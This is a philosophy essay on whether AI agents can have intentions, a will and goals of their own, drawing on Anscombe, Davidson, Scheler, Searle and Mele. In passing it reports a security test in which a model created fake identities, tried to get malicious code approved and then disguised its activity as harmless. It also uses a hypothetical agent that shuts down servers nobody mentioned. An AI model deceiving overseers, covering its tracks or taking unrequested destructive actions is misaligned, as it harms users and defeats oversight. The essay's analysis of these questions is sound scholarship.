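# Whether artificial systems can have intentions, a will and goals of their own

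## What acting, intending and willing mean

The philosophy of action studies what it is to do something, as opposed to having something happen to you. Its usual subjects are people and, to a lesser extent, animals. A newer candidate is the "AI agent", software that takes a goal in ordinary language, works out steps towards it and carries them out with little human help. Companies began to market AI agents at the end of 2024, according to *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). This software sometimes does things nobody asked for. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) cites a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5, a model from the company Anthropic, set up several fake identities and tried to talk a software maintainer into approving malicious code. Saying that the model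 "tried to" do this attributes an intention to it, and philosophers disagree about whether such a description can be literally true of a machine.

Some hold that every intention has to start in a person, so a machine's purposes are always someone else's. Others argue that mathematics cannot model the kind of system that has a will, or that only living things have goals. Other philosophers reject all of these views and hold that the right internal organisation is enough for a system to have intentions, a will and goals, whatever it is made of. The disagreement is partly about words. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports on a symposium that brought philosophers and AI researchers together because the two groups use "agent" differently, and because people in public discussion shift from the engineers' sense to the philosophers' without noticing.

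### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model is a program that engineers train on a vast amount of text until it can continue almost any passage plausibly. By itself it only produces text. Mitchell and colleagues describe the steps from such a model to an agent as a scale of who controls what. At the bottom, the surrounding program just prints the model's output. One step up, the output determines which of two programmer-written branches the program follows. At the next level, the output names a tool, such as a search engine or a command on a company's network, and the settings to run it with. This then becomes a loop in which the program runs the tool, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again, until the output signals that the task is over. People still decide which tools exist, but the system determines which one runs, when and how. At the top of the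 scale, the model writes new code, the program executes it, and Mitchell and colleagues list only the system as in control. In current usage, an AI agent is a language model in such a loop, with tools and some form of memory.

Suppose a finance manager instructs a system of this kind to cut the company's computing bill. The model's first output requests the latest invoice, which shows a charge for sixty servers. The second requests usage records, which show that eleven of the servers have had almost no traffic for a month. The third sends those eleven a shutdown command. The next invoice is lower, but nobody had mentioned that one of the eleven servers ran a report the accounts department needs every quarter.

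The manager supplied the aim. Nobody said anything about idle servers, or about shutting things down.

### Behaviour, action and the will

If a technician had done the same, everyone would say that the technician turned the servers off. Ludwig Wittgenstein raised the general problem when he asked what is left of raising your arm if you take away the fact that your arm goes up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the example of a sleeper whose arm goes up because someone tickles them. That bodily movement is behaviour, while raising an arm is an action, something an agent does. Markus Schlosser's *Agency*, in the same encyclopedia, defines an agent as a being with the capacity to act. Agency is that capacity, though some writers, including Schlosser, use the word for its exercise.

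Early modern philosophers, including Descartes and Hobbes, answered the arm question by saying that a movement is an action when an act of will causes it. On this view, the will is the capacity to set oneself to make something real, and willing is the exercise of that capacity. Gilbert Ryle objected in 1949 that this answer starts a regress. If a movement needs an act of will behind it to count as something one does, and the act of will is also something one does, then that act seems to need another behind it, and so on. Defenders reply that acts of will are actions by their own nature and need nothing earlier. This stops the regress, but it takes as basic what a theory of action was supposed to explain, and Schlosser gives that as the reason most philosophers now reject the view. Much of the field moved from the will to intention, though Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that the structure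 of the will is what separates persons from other agents.

### Intention, intentionality and wanting

An intention is the state of being set on doing something or bringing something about. Kieran Setiya distinguishes three main uses of the word in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009). Someone can intend to do a thing later, do one thing with the intention of achieving another, or do a thing intentionally, meaning on purpose.

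Intentionality is the property of being about or directed at something. Beliefs, hopes and fears have it as much as intentions do, so a state can have intentionality without being an intention. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, one person hopes that snow is white while another believes it without hoping it. Both states are about snow, but neither person intends anything. The difference matters for machines because people easily take evidence for one as evidence for the other. If researchers showed that something inside the model represents the eleven servers as idle, that would be evidence of intentionality, but it would leave open whether the system intended to do anything about them.

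A person can also want something without intending to get it. Someone can want clean teeth, know that a dentist would clean them, and still stay at home for years. To go, they must intend to go, and an intention settles what to do in a way that a desire does not. Michael Bratman developed this point into a theory of intentions as plans. A model's standing tendency to favour cheaper options would be at most the machine counterpart of a desire.

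### Anscombe's question and Davidson's causes

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, identified intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. "Why did you knock the cup off the table?" "I thought I saw a face at the window and it made me jump" gives only a cause. "Why did you kill him?" "He killed my father" gives a reason. The question does not apply if the person can answer "I was not aware I was doing that", or if the movement is involuntary, such as the jerk of a muscle on falling asleep. It still applies if the answer is "For no particular reason", since that answer accepts the question. Because one action has many true descriptions, the question may apply under one of them but not another. *Anscombe’s Intention*, a teaching page from God and the Good Life at the University of Notre Dame,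 reprints the case of a man who knows that he is sawing a plank but not that the plank is Smith's, and so does not saw Smith's plank intentionally. Anscombe denied that "intentional" names an extra feature present in the action at the time, and thought it a mistake to look for the real intention, or the act of will, in some inner event that starts the movement.

The American philosopher Donald Davidson (2001), in a paper first published in 1963 and collected in *Essays on Actions and Events*, agreed that a reason shows what favoured an action from the agent's point of view, but thought this left something out. The "primary reason" for an action consists of a pro attitude (any favourable attitude, from a lifelong principle to a passing urge) towards actions of some kind, and a belief that this action is of that kind. A man flips a switch because he wants the light on and believes that flipping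 the switch will turn it on. Davidson also claimed that the primary reason causes the action. Someone can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Larry, who wants a haircut and a cream soda, and believes he can get both at Gus the barber's. He goes for the haircut. Either desire would justify the trip, so Davidson concluded that the difference between them must lie in which one caused it.

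The causal account has a well-known problem, which Davidson was among the first to point out. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on the rope and believes that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. The right belief and desire cause the right movement, yet he does not let go intentionally. Many proposed repairs require the attitude to keep guiding the movement, not just to start it. In a machine version of the case, an agent instructed to lower a bill requests billing data so often that it overloads the control system, and the eleven servers go down. The instruction is among the causes of the lower bill, but the bill falls by accident.

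Davidson also changed his mind about intending. In 1963 he expected it to be simple to explain once one understood what it is to act with an intention, but he later wrote that it was the hardest of the three uses and seemed the basic one. A person can intend to review a book before opening it, so an intention can exist before there is any action for it to belong to.

The two accounts call for different evidence about the server agent. On Anscombe's account, one would start by asking the system why it acted. If the manager types "Why did you shut those machines down?", the system will very probably print that they were idle and that running them cost money, which has the form of a reason. If the manager asks why it stopped the quarterly report, it may well print that it had no information about any report, which is how a person would reject the question. But the model learned from much text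 in which people answer such questions, so a fluent answer from it is weaker evidence of intention than one from the technician. Even a person's answer is not proof, since, as Anscombe remarked, "I was not aware" may be a lie. Silence would not prove that the system lacked intentions either, because Anscombe held that animals have intentions although they cannot answer.

On Davidson's account, what produced the shutdown command matters more than the printed answer. The system would need a state that favours a lower bill and another that represents the shutdown as a way to get one, and the two together would have to cause the command. Philosophers also disagree about whether such states would count as a "pro attitude" and a "belief". For Daniel Dennett they roughly would, if using those names helped to predict the system. Schlosser notes that most defenders of the causal account also require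 internal states that really have the right content. Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher at Stockholm University, told the symposium that language models have no such states and are statistical systems that reproduce patterns in text. Mitchell and colleagues make the weaker claim that AI agents "are not known to have mental states", which seems safer until someone has settled what would count as finding one.

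### What engineers mean by an agent

Computer scientists set the bar far lower. The standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, counts as an agent "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on it through effectors; the wording comes from the 1995 edition, which Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, quote. Roli, in *Intelligent agents*, a revised set of slides from the book, lists thermostats next to humans and robots. In mathematical terms such an agent is a function

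f : P* → A

where P* is the set of all possible histories of inputs and A is the set of available actions. For a toy vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, the function takes "square A, dirty" to "suck" and "square A, clean" to "move right".

The textbook definition does not mention reasons, beliefs or wants, and by "action" it means only output. The server agent meets this definition, but so does the thermostat, even though Anscombe's question does not apply to it and few people would say it has the attitudes Davidson described. The definition works well for comparing engineering designs, but it cannot support an argument that AI systems act in the sense that concerned Anscombe and Davidson.

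Miehling and colleagues propose a stricter condition, which they call functional agency. A system has it if it generates actions towards an objective, represents how actions relate to outcomes, and adapts when that relation changes. The thermostat no longer qualifies, because its response to a temperature is fixed. They add that functional agency is autonomy in means, and that autonomy in ends, where a system generates its own goals, is a stronger condition.

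That distinction also separates two uses of the word "autonomy". Engineers call a system autonomous when it runs without human direction, while in philosophy the word usually implies acting on goals that are one's own. The server agent had plenty of autonomy in the engineering sense, since it found the idle machines by itself. It would have more if it ran unattended for a month, but every goal it pursued would still come from the manager.

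### Three questions about the servers

At the symposium Facal reports on, the philosopher Jeff Sebo advised against asking whether AI systems are "really" agents. He distinguishes minimal agency (goal-directed behaviour that adapts to its surroundings) from intentional agency, which adds beliefs, desires and intentions, and from rational agency, which adds the ability to reflect on and revise them. The server case supports this advice, because "did it really act?" combines at least three questions that can have different answers.

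Whether the agent intended the lower bill depends on whether it was set on that result, with the shutdown as a means to it and not just the next output in a series. Anscombe's and Davidson's accounts both bear on this question, and neither requires the goal to come from the one who acts. A technician given the same instruction would intend the lower bill even though the idea was the manager's.

People with opposing views of the will can both deny that the system willed the lower bill. Someone who agrees with Ryle that acts of will are a philosopher's invention may say that neither the system nor the technician willed it, though both had intentions. Someone who thinks that willing is a real and separate capacity can accept that the system does every kind of planning and still find nothing in it that set itself to bring about the lower bill.

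A further question is whether the goal was the agent's own or its user's. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre, another speaker, held that AI agents interact and adapt but that people assign them their goals from outside, and most participants agreed about current systems. Sebo cautioned that biology and upbringing shape human beings from outside too, and that we should not hold machines to a stricter standard than people. The manager, for example, wants a lower bill because the company's owners do. If that goal can still become the manager's own, the typed instruction is not enough to show that the agent's goal belonged to someone else.

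## Max Scheler's account of the will

The German philosopher Max Scheler (1874–1928) thought willing was real and distinct from wanting, whereas Ryle thought philosophers had invented acts of will. Scheler described in unusual detail how willing comes about. He was one of the early phenomenologists, who tried to describe experience as people live it before explaining it with theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Scheler*, he was perhaps the most creative of them, and later readers neglected him partly because the Nazis suppressed his books. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, two present-day critics of AI, draw on him to argue that no machine can have a will.

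Scheler gave two accounts of willing. The earlier is in his main work on ethics, *Formalism in Ethics and Non-Formal Ethics of Values* (two parts, 1913 and 1916). The later is in a short book, *The Human Place in the Cosmos* (*Die Stellung des Menschen im Kosmos*, 1928). Both accounts hold that values come before purposes, but they differ over where the will gets its force.

### From a felt value to a deed

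Suppose a man has not spoken to his sister for two years. At dinner one evening he becomes restless, but he could not say what he wants. When a friend offers him another drink, he notices that this is not what he wants, and when someone mentions a sister, he notices that what he wants has to do with his own sister.

Scheler calls this restlessness striving, his word for everything from a vague stirring to a firm resolve. Some striving only leads away from something, like the urge to get out of a stuffy room. Some has a direction before the person has any picture of where it leads, as the man's restlessness does. On Scheler's account, its direction comes from a value, the worth of being on good terms with her, which the man feels before he pictures anything. A value is a quality such as pleasant, useful, noble or holy. People grasp values by feeling, much as they grasp colours by seeing, and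 do not create them by wanting something. Scheler even held that a thing has value for us before we perceive it or know what it is.

Scheler then distinguishes goals from purposes, which people treat as the same in everyday speech. A goal is whatever the striving is directed towards. It lies in the striving itself, so the man does not need to imagine it first. Every goal contains a felt value and may also contain a picture, which comes to the man a little later when he imagines his sister's voice on the telephone. Speaking to her tonight becomes a purpose of his will only when he represents the conversation to himself as a state of affairs distinct from his longing for it, and takes it as something to make real. If he only wished that the quarrel had never happened, he would have the value and a picture but no purpose, since he would not be setting himself to do anything.

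So nothing can become a purpose unless it was a goal first. But a goal need not become a purpose, since the man might have stayed restless all evening and gone home. Deliberation, decision and the will to do something in particular come after the purpose. When he finds the number and dials, he wills the conversation and not the separate movements of his thumb, which follow along. If she has changed her number, the deed fails, but he has still willed it.

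Scheler worked out this order in response to Kant, who thought that people whose will is directed by a desired object are ultimately seeking pleasure. According to Drozdek (2013), Scheler agreed with Kant in rejecting any ethics built on goods or purposes, but thought Kant was wrong to suppose that values are abstractions from goods. The well-being of a state is a good, and what people count as such a good changes over the centuries. Yet people also criticise the goods of their own culture, which they could not do without access to values apart from those goods.

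Scheler also held that values have an objective rank, rising from pleasure through utility, life and culture to the holy. People grasp this rank in preferring one value to another, as the man does when he feels that making peace with his sister matters more than a comfortable evening. The ranking is the weakest part of the early account, because Scheler's evidence for it is that higher values last longer and satisfy more deeply, which leaves him with little to say to someone who honestly feels a different order.

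Scheler could accept Davidson's kind of explanation, on which the man calls because he favours making peace and believes that a call would help. But he would add that the man favours making peace because he has felt that peace is worth having. A system with states that favour an outcome and bring it about might satisfy Davidson, but Scheler would still ask whether the outcome matters to the system.

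### The person as a unity of acts

According to Scheler, only persons feel values in their order of rank. He defines a person as the concrete unity of acts of different kinds, such as loving, judging and willing. These acts are "intentional" in the sense that each is directed at something. When the man misses his sister, judges that he treated her unfairly and resolves to call, the same person is present in all three acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this unity to a style, an individual way of loving and of finding meaning in the world. Scheler does not think of the person as a thing behind the acts or as their sum. *Life and Spirit in Max Scheler's Philosophy* (Sandmeyer, 2012) adds that a person in this sense is always a particular embodied individual, neither pure consciousness nor pure body.

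Scheler concluded that nobody can make a person into an object. A thing becomes an object when someone directs an act at it, such as looking at it or thinking about it, and the person is the one who performs such acts. A man can observe his own anger, because anger is an event in time that he can attend to, but he cannot observe his own observing in the same way. Words such as "ego", "mind" and "psyche" name states, functions or capacities, and Scheler allowed that we can study all of those. He thought we come to know another person differently, by carrying out their acts along with them and so understanding from within what they will and love. He liked Goethe's remark that he had loved a woman called Lili too much to have observed her.

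If this is right, it limits what a model of a human being could contain. To model something is to treat it as an object with states and to give rules for how those states change. A psychologist might model the man's moods, memory, habits and skill at tracking down a telephone number. On Scheler's view, the model would still leave out the person who makes the call, and so would a machine built from it. The argument rules out designing a person, but it does not show that an artificial person is impossible, since people can bring a person into existence without a model, as parents do.

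Ryle had a less mysterious explanation for why we never observe our own acts as we perform them. Someone who comments on what they are doing performs a new act, which the comment does not cover. A further comment can cover that act, but not itself. The same limit applies to a diarist recording the writing of the current sentence and to a program logging its own operations. If Ryle's explanation is complete, then resisting observation in this way does not distinguish persons from machines.

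Scheler said the same of other people, whom we could observe without any such loop, and a defender can point to this in reply. But for other people he mostly appeals to experience. Watching someone coolly does feel different from understanding them, though we may be attending to the same thing in both cases, with only our attitude changed.

### What Scheler granted to apes

Scheler's 1928 book begins its account of the person with the capacities that human beings share with other living things. Wunsch (2011), in *Zur Standardkritik an Schelers Anthropologie und ihren Grenzen*, notes that Scheler follows Aristotle in holding that all living things, even plants, have a psychic side. In plants it consists only of a vital impulse, a pull "towards" or "away from" without any sensation or consciousness. The same impulse supplies the energy for all higher activities, and Scheler compares it to steam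 that drives even the purest thinking.

Above it comes instinct, which serves the species and runs in a fixed rhythm. An animal may prepare sensibly for a winter it has never experienced, and its ability to do so doesn't depend on how many attempts it has made. The next level, associative memory, does depend on repeated attempts. The animal repeats movements that happened to satisfy a drive, and its behaviour slowly improves. The highest of the four levels is practical intelligence, which an animal shows when it suddenly does something suitable in a situation new to both its species and itself, regardless of how many attempts it has made before.

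Scheler's evidence for the highest level came from Wolfgang Köhler's experiments with chimpanzees on Tenerife. Köhler placed fruit out of the animals' reach and left them sticks, ropes and boxes, or sticks that fitted together. Some chimpanzees raked in the fruit with a piece of wire, a straw, the brim of a straw hat or a blanket from their sleeping quarters. Instinct might explain the use of a stick, which resembles a branch, but it hardly explains the use of a blanket. Scheler thought that the desire for the fruit reorganises what the animal sees, so that it sees the blanket as a tool for fetching fruit. Many psychologists of the time attributed all this behaviour to instinct and memory. Scheler sided with Köhler, and he also credited animals with real choice, since they can pass up a small immediate advantage for a larger one later.

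Scheler went further in a footnote, where he wrote that the difference between a clever chimpanzee and Thomas Edison, considered only as a technician, is very large but still one of degree. He wrote that even if intelligence and the capacity to choose increased to infinity, they would not produce what makes human beings special. This makes him an unusual ally for those who deny that machines have wills, because his position does not depend on machines being bad at anything.

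Scheler holds that the chimpanzee lacks a will that outlasts its changing impulses. He remarks that an animal always ends up somewhere other than where it originally "wanted" to go, and he quotes Nietzsche's description of man as the animal that can promise. Some of his claims about animals have not held up. He thought that a dog could live in a garden for years without forming an overall picture of it, but Edward Tolman argued in 1948, from how rats navigate mazes, that even rats form something like a map. Scheler's main claim about the will does not depend on his view of dogs.

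### Spirit and the power to refuse

Scheler uses the word "spirit" for what animals lack, which includes reason but also love, remorse, reverence and free decision. A being with spirit can respond to what a thing is, whether or not the thing serves its needs. In Scheler's example, a person with a pain in the arm can use practical intelligence to work out what caused it and how to get rid of it. But the same person can also consider the pain as an instance of pain in general, and wonder what pain is and why the world contains any.

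In Scheler's account, an animal's behaviour starts from the state of its nervous system and its drives, changes its surroundings in a way that serves the leading drive, and ends with the animal in a new state. A person's action can start instead from the thing itself. The man on the telephone may act because his sister is alone and hurt, and not to relieve his own discomfort. He then freely holds back an impulse, such as the urge to hang up, or releases one he had been holding back. He values the result, that they are speaking again, for its own sake. Because human beings can refuse their drives in this way, Scheler called man the "ascetic of life".

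In his late account, Scheler held that spirit has no energy of its own. He thought that the lower forms of being are powerful and that the higher forms can become real only through them. He opposed an old Greek view that ideas have power in themselves. He also opposed what he called the negative theory, which he found in Schopenhauer and the later Freud, that the higher activities of the mind first arise from the repression of drives. In response to this theory, he asked what does the repressing, and for what purpose.

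Suppose that each time the man reaches for the telephone, he remembers his sister shouting at him at their father's funeral, and his anger returns. On Scheler's account, he cannot switch off the anger or manufacture affection, but he can stop dwelling on the funeral and keep picturing her opening her front door. There is then less to provoke his anger, and the attachment he already had to her has an object and gives him the force to dial. Scheler calls holding an idea or value before the mind "guidance", and checking and releasing impulses "steering". He says that the will steers by offering or withholding images, which he compares to bait, and that it cannot create, destroy, increase or reduce drive energy.

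Scheler thought that if the man resolves only to stop being angry, he will keep thinking about the anger and make it worse. He found the same experience in the apostle Paul's remarks on how the law provokes sin. He therefore advised people to overcome a bad inclination indirectly, by giving their energy to something they recognise as worthwhile.

In the early book, Scheler treated striving as directed at values from the start and spirit as active and leading, so there was no puzzle about where the force comes from. By 1928 he described the vital impulse as originally blind to ideas and values, so spirit had to connect the impulse to them without any strength of its own. Along with this, his idea of God changed from an all-powerful creator to a God who becomes real only in the course of the world's history. Sandmeyer nevertheless finds the division between life and spirit throughout Scheler's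 work and traces it to Scheler's teacher Rudolf Eucken. He also calls the idea that a powerless spirit can direct the drives "highly enigmatic" and observes that Scheler offers little argument for it.

### Cassirer's objection to a powerless spirit

The German philosopher Ernst Cassirer pressed this point in a 1930 essay. He asked how spirit can hold back a drive if it has no power at all, since holding something back seems to take strength, just as pushing does. *Die Stellung des Menschen im Kosmos* makes the problem worse. Scheler says there that spirit acquires energy when a person refuses a drive, but also that the refusal is already an act of the spiritual will. He therefore faces the same question he put to Freud, about what does the repressing.

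One answer is that steering takes far less force than driving. A railway worker who sets the points can send a heavy train down another line without adding to its motion. But setting the points still takes some effort. Scheler accepted that acts of spirit get all their energy from the drives, and inferred that they always have a counterpart in the body. He could therefore say that the man turns his thoughts from the funeral with energy from another drive, but that doesn't explain where the energy for the first refusal came from. Nor could Scheler say that human beings simply have drive energy to spare, because he argued that a surplus of drive is more likely to result from the refusal of drives than to cause it.

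I think Scheler's comparison with life offered him a better answer. He says that spirit relates to life roughly as life relates to inorganic matter. A living thing adds no force to the forces of chemistry, yet its structure determines what those forces build. His contemporary Nicolai Hartmann developed a general theory of how higher layers of reality depend on lower ones but still have their own laws, and Wunsch argues that this theory makes philosophical anthropology considerably more convincing.

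This answers Cassirer but creates a difficulty for Scheler. If spirit works as structure does, then a will seems to be a certain organisation of drives, and one may ask why the parts have to be alive. Cassirer's own solution tended the same way. He distinguished the energy that produces effects from the energy that gives things form, attributed the second to spirit, and denied that spirit enters life from outside.

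### Wojtyła and Hildebrand on who decides

Karol Wojtyła, the Polish philosopher who later became Pope John Paul II, wrote a thesis on Scheler's ethics in the 1950s. He complained that Scheler describes in detail how values appear to people and move them, but says much less about a person's experience of causing an act. When the man dials, he is aware that he is making this happen and that he could leave it undone. That is why he can take credit for the call, or blame himself if he never makes it. If he is only the unity of his acts, they seem to occur in him without his causing them.

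Scheler's defenders can point out that for him the person performs acts and exists only in performing them. He denied that a thing stands behind the acts, because a thing would be an object. The late book also says that the free checking of an impulse starts from the centre of the person. This shows that Scheler's person is not a spectator. But performing an act may not be the same as causing it, and Scheler did not explain the causing. Anyone who wants to trace every intention to a person as its source would do better with Wojtyła's idea of a person than with Scheler's.

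According to Montes (2021), in *Freedom as Self-Donation*, Scheler's close friend Dietrich von Hildebrand worried that Scheler lets the good determine the will, much as Socrates did when he taught that nobody who truly knows the good acts against it. Scheler did hold something like this in an early book, where he argued that a person who feels a higher value fully and clearly will also will it. Hildebrand thought that a man could feel quite clearly how much making peace would be worth and still refuse, out of pride, to telephone. The man gives himself to the value or withholds himself from it by a free "let it be" (in Latin, *fiat*). Montes adds that the will can exercise this freedom only in response to values the person has already felt. Hildebrand also thought that people have a freedom with regard to their feelings. The man cannot produce affection at will, but he can endorse the affection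 he finds in himself or disown his resentment.

Scheler could reply that pride had dulled the man's feeling, so he did not fully grasp the value. But unless we can tell whether the feeling was complete without relying on whether he made the call, no case could count against the theory. Scheler's late account accommodates Hildebrand's example more easily, because in that account the man might feel the value and still fail to withhold the images that feed his pride.

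Scheler's late account of the will still differs from Hildebrand's. Scheler describes two operations, *non fiat* and *non non fiat*, which amount to refusing an impulse and lifting the refusal. In his view, all the positive force comes from the drives. Hildebrand thinks the will can also affirm, which seems closer to what it is like to decide to make a difficult call.

### What a machine would lack on Scheler's terms

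Scheler did not discuss computers, so any verdict on them is an inference from what he wrote about animals, persons and inorganic things. The agent that shut down eleven idle servers did something that looks much like practical intelligence, since nobody had described the situation to it and it found a suitable step without trying others first. Scheler defined intelligent behaviour without reference to inner processes, which supports calling the agent's behaviour intelligent, but he defined it for living beings. In apes, practical intelligence serves a drive or a need. The agent would have the top level of his scheme without the bottom one, and the scheme has no place for that combination.

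Training can give a model strong tendencies, and further training can add others that check them, so from outside the result resembles an impulse and its restraint. Scheler could admit the resemblance and still deny that the model has drives, because for him a drive is the inner side of a life. Some philosophers reach a similar conclusion from biology alone, without his idea of spirit. Without drives, a will would also have nothing to steer. A model that declines a request would not be refusing anything in Scheler's sense, because it would have no impulse of its own to hold back.

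For Scheler, a purpose depends on a goal, and a goal depends on a value that someone feels. The instruction to lower the bill has the form of a purpose, because it represents a state of affairs as something to bring about. But if the agent feels nothing, the value must come from elsewhere, presumably from the manager who wanted to save money.

Scheler's methods make it harder to settle whether there is a person in the machine. He held that a person cannot be an object, so inspecting the program could neither reveal a person nor rule one out. He would have us rely on understanding, which means following someone's acts from within, and some chatbot users believe they do this. To exclude the machine, he would have to rely on his view that inorganic things have no inner being, which he held mainly because they have no unity of their own. Where one inorganic thing ends and another begins depends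 on how we divide them up, whereas dividing a living thing destroys it. This reason seems more convincing for a stone than for a system that monitors and repairs itself. But it has some force against current AI agents, because an operator can copy one onto a hundred machines, and whether there are then a hundred agents or one seems to depend on what we want to count.

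## The argument that every intention comes from a person

Scheler traced every purpose back to a value that somebody feels. The personal source claim is, more bluntly, that every genuine intention originates in a person. If so, the agent that shut down eleven idle servers was carrying out the manager's intention and had none of its own, and better planning or a longer memory would not change that.

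Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith defend the part of this claim that concerns machines. Landgrebe trained as a physician and biochemist and founded a German AI company, and Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue mainly that mathematics cannot model a human mind well enough for anyone to engineer one. They also have a shorter argument about intentions, which one can assess separately. In steps, it runs roughly like this:

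1. Only a conscious being has intentional states such as beliefs, desires and intentions.
2. Machines are not conscious.
3. So machines have no intentional states. A machine's states are those of the algorithm it runs, which fixes what the states can be and how one leads to the next.
4. Whatever purpose a machine serves is the purpose of the people who build or use it, even when its output is random.
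5. So there is no machine will. Any will at work in a machine is a human one.

The philosopher Anders Søgaard imagined a machine with a radio and a camera that learns what words refer to. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, objected that he was assuming the machine had a will, and therefore a consciousness, to motivate it. They also explained why a language model's output looks as if somebody meant it. Speakers put words in a certain order because they intend to say something. Once the sentence is written down, only a trace of that intention remains, in the way the words fit together. Training fits a model to a vast number of these traces. On this account, the server agent's printed explanation that the machines were idle has a meaning only because the manager reads one into it.

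The University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) reports the co-writers' view that every AI application rests on human intentions, including intentions to produce random outputs. The abstract of *Where this is no will there is no way* (2023), an interview by Thomson, identifies these people as the staff of companies such as OpenAI and Google, and the users who give chatbots their power. Rehak (2025) similarly writes in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* that AI systems get their "intentions" from outside, and that if a chatbot answers the same question in different ways, it is because its developers deliberately built in random settings.

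The point about consciousness is separate from the point about origin. If intending requires consciousness and no machine can be conscious, then machines intend nothing, wherever their goals came from. The point about origin adds something only if it shows that even a conscious machine's purposes would belong to its makers.

### Searle's thirsty lawn

Landgrebe and Smith draw on the American philosopher John Searle's distinction between intrinsic and as-if intentionality. When someone who has not drunk all day says "I'm thirsty", the desire to drink is intrinsic, because it exists whatever anyone else thinks. When a gardener says that the lawn is thirsty, the intentionality is only as-if, a convenient way of talking about something that has no mental states. Searle warned that unless we keep the two apart, we would have to say that everything has a mind, since even water running downhill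 behaves as if it were looking for the quickest way to the bottom.

Landgrebe and Smith apply a related distinction of Searle's to computers. They say the processes inside a computer go on whether or not anyone is watching, but mean something only to an observer who interprets them. Consciousness does not depend on observers, so they conclude that we can never realistically attribute it to those processes. This conclusion goes too far. Interpreting a machine as conscious cannot make it conscious, but that doesn't rule out that it is. A nurse who writes "in pain" on a chart does not create the pain, yet the patient may well be in pain.

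Searle's best-known argument, from 1980, gives them more support. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. He uses it to match incoming Chinese symbols to outgoing ones so well that people outside take him for a Chinese speaker, though he understands none of it. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. The same reasoning seems to apply to intending, since the man could work through the server agent's program by hand and produce the shutdown command without wanting a lower bill. But Searle thought that brains produce minds through their particular biology, and he left open whether some artefact might have the same powers. His argument therefore counts against the idea that software is enough for a will, but it doesn't support the claim that no machine could ever have one.

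Searle also had to allow for intentions that a person isn't currently thinking about. A technician who intends to replace a disk on Friday still intends it while asleep on Wednesday night. Searle answered that an unconscious state counts as mental if it could become conscious, so the first step of the argument should be about beings capable of consciousness.

Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, distinguish the technician from the lawn in another way. To them, an intention is a state that sets an aim, starts a search for means, keeps the search going when something blocks it, and ends it once the aim is reached. The lawn has no such state, and neither does the water, which stops at a dam. The server agent may have one. Its stored instruction affects which commands it issues even when nobody is present, so functionalists deny that an observer has to supply the intention.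 If Searle objects that the man in the room intends nothing, they can answer that the intention belongs to the whole system, of which the man is only one part.

Daniel Dennett rejected the idea of intrinsic intentionality. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, notes that Dennett counted computers as intentional systems but not as moral agents, and suggests that this could put them in a similar position to infants and complex animals. Spiegel also doubts that anyone can draw a sharp line between beings with experience and mere algorithms while it remains unclear what experience is. This is a fair objection to the second step, but it doesn't establish functionalism, because someone who doesn't know what consciousness is can't rule out that intending requires it.

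### Whose purpose is it?

Landgrebe and Smith say that a machine's purposes are still the purposes of the people who wanted it. This goes further than the undisputed point that current AI systems exist because people wanted them. Random output is a poor example for their claim. Someone who runs a raffle intends somebody to win, but not ticket 212 in particular. Similarly, the developers Rehak has in mind intend a chatbot's answers to vary. If chance leads an agent to one plan rather than another, the developers did not intend that particular plan.

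The manager did not intend to stop the quarterly report either, though shutting down that server did serve the manager's aim. The behaviour of Mythos 5 in its security test is harder to describe in this way. Fourie adds that when someone challenged the model, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. People had set the model's goal, but it's hard to believe that any of them was aiming at a cover-up. Landgrebe and Smith could call this a malfunction, since they accept that machines do not always behave as their builders intend. But a malfunction usually makes a device worse at its task, and this step looked suited to the task. They could also say that nobody, including the model, aimed at the cover-up. But then they would be relying on the claim that machines have no intentional states, and it would no longer matter who built the model.

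Jeff Sebo pointed out that human purposes have outside origins too. In 1987 Dennett imagined someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and must sleep in a capsule until then. A robot has to guard the capsule and find energy for it in conditions nobody can foresee, so it must make plans and sometimes cooperate with other robots. Dennett argued that if the robot's purposes are really its owner's, then ours are really those of our genes, because natural selection shaped our bodies to carry genes into the future.

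The natural reply is that a designed purpose differs from an evolved one because another mind chose it. A robot's purposes can belong to its owner, who is a person. Genes do not want anything and evolution is not a person, so our purposes cannot belong to either. The American philosopher Alfred Mele devised a case that tests this reply, although he was addressing a different question.

### A man designed for one vote

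Kearns (2011), in *Aborting the zygote argument*, quotes Mele's case in full. A goddess, Diana, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. The universe is deterministic, meaning that its past and its laws allow only one future, and Diana knows enough about both to predict it. She assembles a fertilised egg inside a woman, Mary, atom by atom, because she has worked out that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. Mele does not specify the event, so suppose it is the building of a bridge and Ernie has the deciding vote on the town council. He is mentally healthy, well informed and self-controlled, and nobody is forcing him. He thinks it over, judges that the bridge is the best option and votes for it.

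Mele's argument is about freedom. Because of the way Diana made him, Ernie is not free or morally responsible. But his origin does not differ importantly from anyone else's in a deterministic universe, so nobody in such a universe is free or morally responsible. One could defend the first premise by saying that Diana causes Ernie's behaviour much as a robot's designers program its responses. Mele is undecided about this premise. Cova reports in *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start* that ordinary people's intuitions about such cases do not support the argument.

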